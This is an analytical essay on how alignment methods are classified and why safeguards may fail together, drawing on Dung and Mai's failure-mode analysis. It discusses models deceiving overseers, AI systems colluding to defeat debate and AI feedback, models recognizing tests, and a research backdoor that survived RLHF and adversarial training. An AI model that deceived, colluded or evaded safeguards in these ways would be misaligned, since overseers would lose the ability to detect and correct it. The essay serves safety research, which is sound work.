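The table also omits differences below the top level. Shen and colleagues divide outer alignment into methods that need people to judge answers unaided and methods for supervising systems that exceed human abilities. They put RLHF in the first group and constitutional AI and debate in the second, so comparing these lower headings would separate RLHF from constitutional AI.

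### Counting the pairs

Different schemes use different category names, so a comparison has to look at which methods they group together. Six methods make 15 pairs. For any two schemes, agreement is

(pairs together in both + pairs apart in both) / 15

The Rand index, unadjusted for chance, is the share of method pairs that two schemes either both group together or both separate. It is 15/15 for the schemes of Shen and colleagues and Ji and colleagues. Both group RLHF with constitutional AI and debate, group steering with sparse autoencoders, and leave adversarial training by itself. However, half the placements in each scheme are inferred, so the perfect score partly reflects those inferences.

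The schemes of Pan and colleagues and of Reis and La Cava are also close, although one sorts methods by whether they change the weights and the other by whether they use a model's internals. They agree on 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, or 93%. Both put RLHF, constitutional AI, debate and adversarial training together (six pairs) and separate these four from steering and sparse autoencoders (eight pairs). They differ only on whether steering and sparse autoencoders belong together.

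Adding just one method, best-of-N sampling, would lower agreement to 15 of 21 pairs, or 71%. Best-of-N sampling leaves the weights unchanged, like steering, but works from a model's outputs, like RLHF. Of the six pairs it adds, the two schemes agree only on the one with sparse autoencoders. Six hand-picked methods can illustrate how schemes differ, but they can't establish how similar the schemes are in general.

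The most distant pair is Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme and Arb's index:

- One pair, RLHF and constitutional AI, is together in both.
- Six pairs are apart in both.
- Five pairs are together only under Hendrycks and colleagues, because alignment covers RLHF, constitutional AI, debate and steering.
- Three pairs are together only in Arb's index, which groups adversarial training with RLHF and constitutional AI, and steering with sparse autoencoders.

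The two schemes therefore agree on 7 of the 15 pairs, or 47%, which is slightly worse than chance. Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme puts six pairs together and Arb's puts four, so shuffling the methods while keeping the group sizes would put an average of 6 × 4/15 = 1.6 pairs together in both. The expected agreement would be (15 − 6 − 4 + 2 × 1.6)/15, or 55%.

But the low score depends heavily on two doubtful placements. Agreement rises to 11/15, or 73%, if debate counts as monitoring in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme and steering goes under Arb's black-box heading instead of its white-box one.

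### The methods that move

The same count can be split by method to show which methods' groupings differ most between schemes. Each method belongs to five pairs, and the six schemes form 15 pairs, so there are 75 comparisons per method. The schemes disagree in 26 of these for adversarial training, 23 each for debate and steering, 19 each for RLHF and constitutional AI, and eight for sparse autoencoders.

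The placement of adversarial training varies most across schemes because its purpose and procedure fit different categories. Schemes that sort methods by problem separate it from RLHF because it aims at robustness, while those that sort by what developers do to the model group the two together because both change the model's weights.

Schemes classify steering differently because it uses a model's internals to change its behaviour. Those that emphasize the internals group it with sparse autoencoders, while those that emphasize the result group it with RLHF. Only Arb's index separates debate from RLHF, because it has a separate heading for plans that use AI to make AI safe. The classification of sparse autoencoders hardly varies, since they are the only one of the six methods that observes a model without changing it.

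Every scheme puts RLHF and constitutional AI in the same category, so the 19 disagreements involving them are all about whether other methods belong there too. A developer who wanted two different safeguards would have good reason to look beyond this pair, whichever scheme they used. But the developer couldn't learn from the schemes whether debate, for example, would be different enough.

### Why independence matters

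When engineers can't make any one safeguard perfect, they often use several so that one can stop what another misses, an approach they call defence in depth. Hendrycks and colleagues apply it to their own categories by drawing areas of safety research as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up.

They explain how the categories differ with the example of a wet floor. A fan that dries the floor is systemic safety, a warning sign is monitoring, and being young enough to fall without serious injury is robustness. Different kinds of protection can still fail together. For example, a power cut at night would stop the fan and leave the sign in the dark.

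The cost of such a shared weakness is easy to calculate. For two safeguards,

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Suppose two safeguards each fail in 10% of dangerous situations. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of those situations. If the second always fails when the first does, both fail in 10%, and the developer gains nothing by adding the second.

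A weakness shared by two safeguards can cause most of their joint failures even if it is fairly rare. Suppose each safeguard fails 10% of the time overall, and both always fail in the 5% of situations where the model deceives its overseers. Each must then also fail in about 5.3% of the remaining situations. If these other failures are independent, the joint failure rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3%. Anyone who tested the safeguards separately would find only that each fails 10% of the time, and could wrongly expect a joint rate of 1%.

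Adding more safeguards with the same weakness would barely help. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai note that ten independent safeguards, each with a 10% failure rate, would fail together only once in ten billion cases. If all ten shared the 5% weakness, they would fail together at least 5% of the time.

It can therefore make sense to choose the less reliable of two safeguards. Suppose a developer already has a safeguard that fails 10% of the time. If a second one fails 5% of the time, but only in cases where the first also fails, both will fail together 5% of the time. If the second instead fails 20% of the time, but independently of the first, both will fail together only 2% of the time. For this reason, Dung and Mai recommend that research often favour methods with unusual weaknesses.

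### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques under seven conditions that might defeat them. Four correspond closely to methods in the table above: RLHF, AI feedback based on a constitution, debate, and representation engineering, which includes steering. The other three are:

- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor
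- iterated amplification, in which people split hard tasks into parts for AI systems
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own

They call a condition a failure mode if it gives the technique a non-negligible chance of failing, so the table below shows possible failures.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
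|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the technique's costs | Iterated amplification; Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps | RLHF; AI feedback; weak-to-strong; debate | Scientist AI |
| Models become strongly deceptive early in training | RLHF; AI feedback; weak-to-strong; representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback; weak-to-strong; debate | Scientist AI |
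| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general | RLHF; AI feedback; weak-to-strong; debate | None |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | RLHF; AI feedback; weak-to-strong; debate | None |
| Models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

Every condition that may cause RLHF to fail may also cause AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization to fail. Dung and Mai explain that all three techniques have the same place in the usual training process and assume that judging answers is easier than producing them. Replacing human raters with an AI model adds another weakness, because the model giving feedback might collude with the model being trained. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these three techniques carries a high risk.

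On these examples, their results fit the behavioural and representational categories better than they fit Arb's index or Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Pairs of behavioural methods share four or five failure modes, while pairs that combine a behavioural and a representational method share one or two. Arb's index puts constitutional AI and debate under different top-level headings, although AI feedback and debate have five failure modes in common. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would put steering, RLHF and debate together under alignment, although representation engineering shares only two failure modes with RLHF and one with debate.

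Dung and Mai see particular promise in combining debate with representation engineering. According to their analysis, debate could expose a deceptive model that had learned to fool representation engineering, and representation engineering could still work if the debaters colluded. The only failure mode they find that threatens both methods is dangerous generalization.

However, this assumes that the conditions occur one at a time. If models colluded and were also deceptive from early in training, collusion could defeat debate and deception could defeat representation engineering. The two conditions may well occur together, since models that hide their aims from people would have more reason to help one another hide them. Developers would also have to make the techniques compatible. Representation engineering can be applied to a finished model, but Dung and Mai note that debate assumes a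 model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process.

### How strong is the evidence?

Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain. They based their ratings on argument rather than on running the techniques together and counting joint failures. They also deliberately left out failure modes too specific to affect many techniques. That is sensible when looking for shared dangers, but it probably makes the techniques look more alike than a complete list would.

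Some of the paper's ratings are also inconsistent. Its summary rates iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but according to its discussion, the AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. The discussion also lists extreme ability as a failure mode for Scientist AI, while the summary marks this as unclear. These differences weaken the paper's claim that the two techniques have the fewest failure modes. They matter less for the overlap between RLHF and AI feedback, where the summary and the discussion agree.

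The ratings for representation engineering may be too generous. Dung and Mai expect it to work on systems of any ability because it finds the internal circuits that produce a behaviour. But Reis and La Cava warn that steering can be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

The two papers disagree more directly about deception. Reis and La Cava cite the argument that a model acting deceptively would probably have to represent deception internally, so researchers might detect the deception even when the model's answers look normal. Dung and Mai accept that sufficiently advanced interpretability might do this, but say nobody can guarantee it. They also worry that using representation engineering in training could teach a model to deceive more effectively. The case for treating behavioural and representational methods as separate safeguards depends largely on who is right.

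There is some experimental evidence that alignment methods can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work from 2024 in which Hubinger and other researchers gave a model a backdoor, so that it behaved badly only when a particular trigger appeared in its prompt. RLHF, fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training did not reliably remove the backdoor, even in combination. Three of the six schemes put adversarial training in a different category from RLHF, so a developer who followed one of them might have expected adversarial training to catch what RLHF missed. Because the researchers inserted the backdoor on purpose, the result does not show how often these methods would fail together in ordinary models.

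### Sorting by what a method depends on

Developers can't assume that methods from different categories will fail independently. Categories are usually based on a method's purpose, when it is applied or the information it uses, and two methods can differ in all of these but still depend on the same thing. For example, RLHF is a training-time method and best-of-N sampling is an inference-time method, but both may rely on the same flawed reward model.

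A scheme for choosing safeguards would sort methods by the conditions under which they fail. It would be a grid rather than a tree, because most methods depend on several things at once, such as raters who can recognize a bad answer, a model that behaves the same way outside training, or AI systems that don't collude. It would also list the specific reward models, training data, people and software that safeguards share. Two filters built on the same base model might share more weaknesses than two different methods built by separate teams.

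Hendrycks and colleagues made a grid showing which of 12 research problems help with each of five hazards, including rare extreme events, dangers nobody has identified, and adversaries and deception. Six of the problems, spread across all four of their categories, help with adversaries and deception. The grid is useful for finding hazards that nobody is working on, but it can't show whether all six defences against deception would miss the same deceptive model.

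To learn whether safeguards fail together, researchers would have to test them in combination and record the joint failures. They would also have to repeat the tests as models improved, because two safeguards that had failed separately might fail together once a model could recognize a test.
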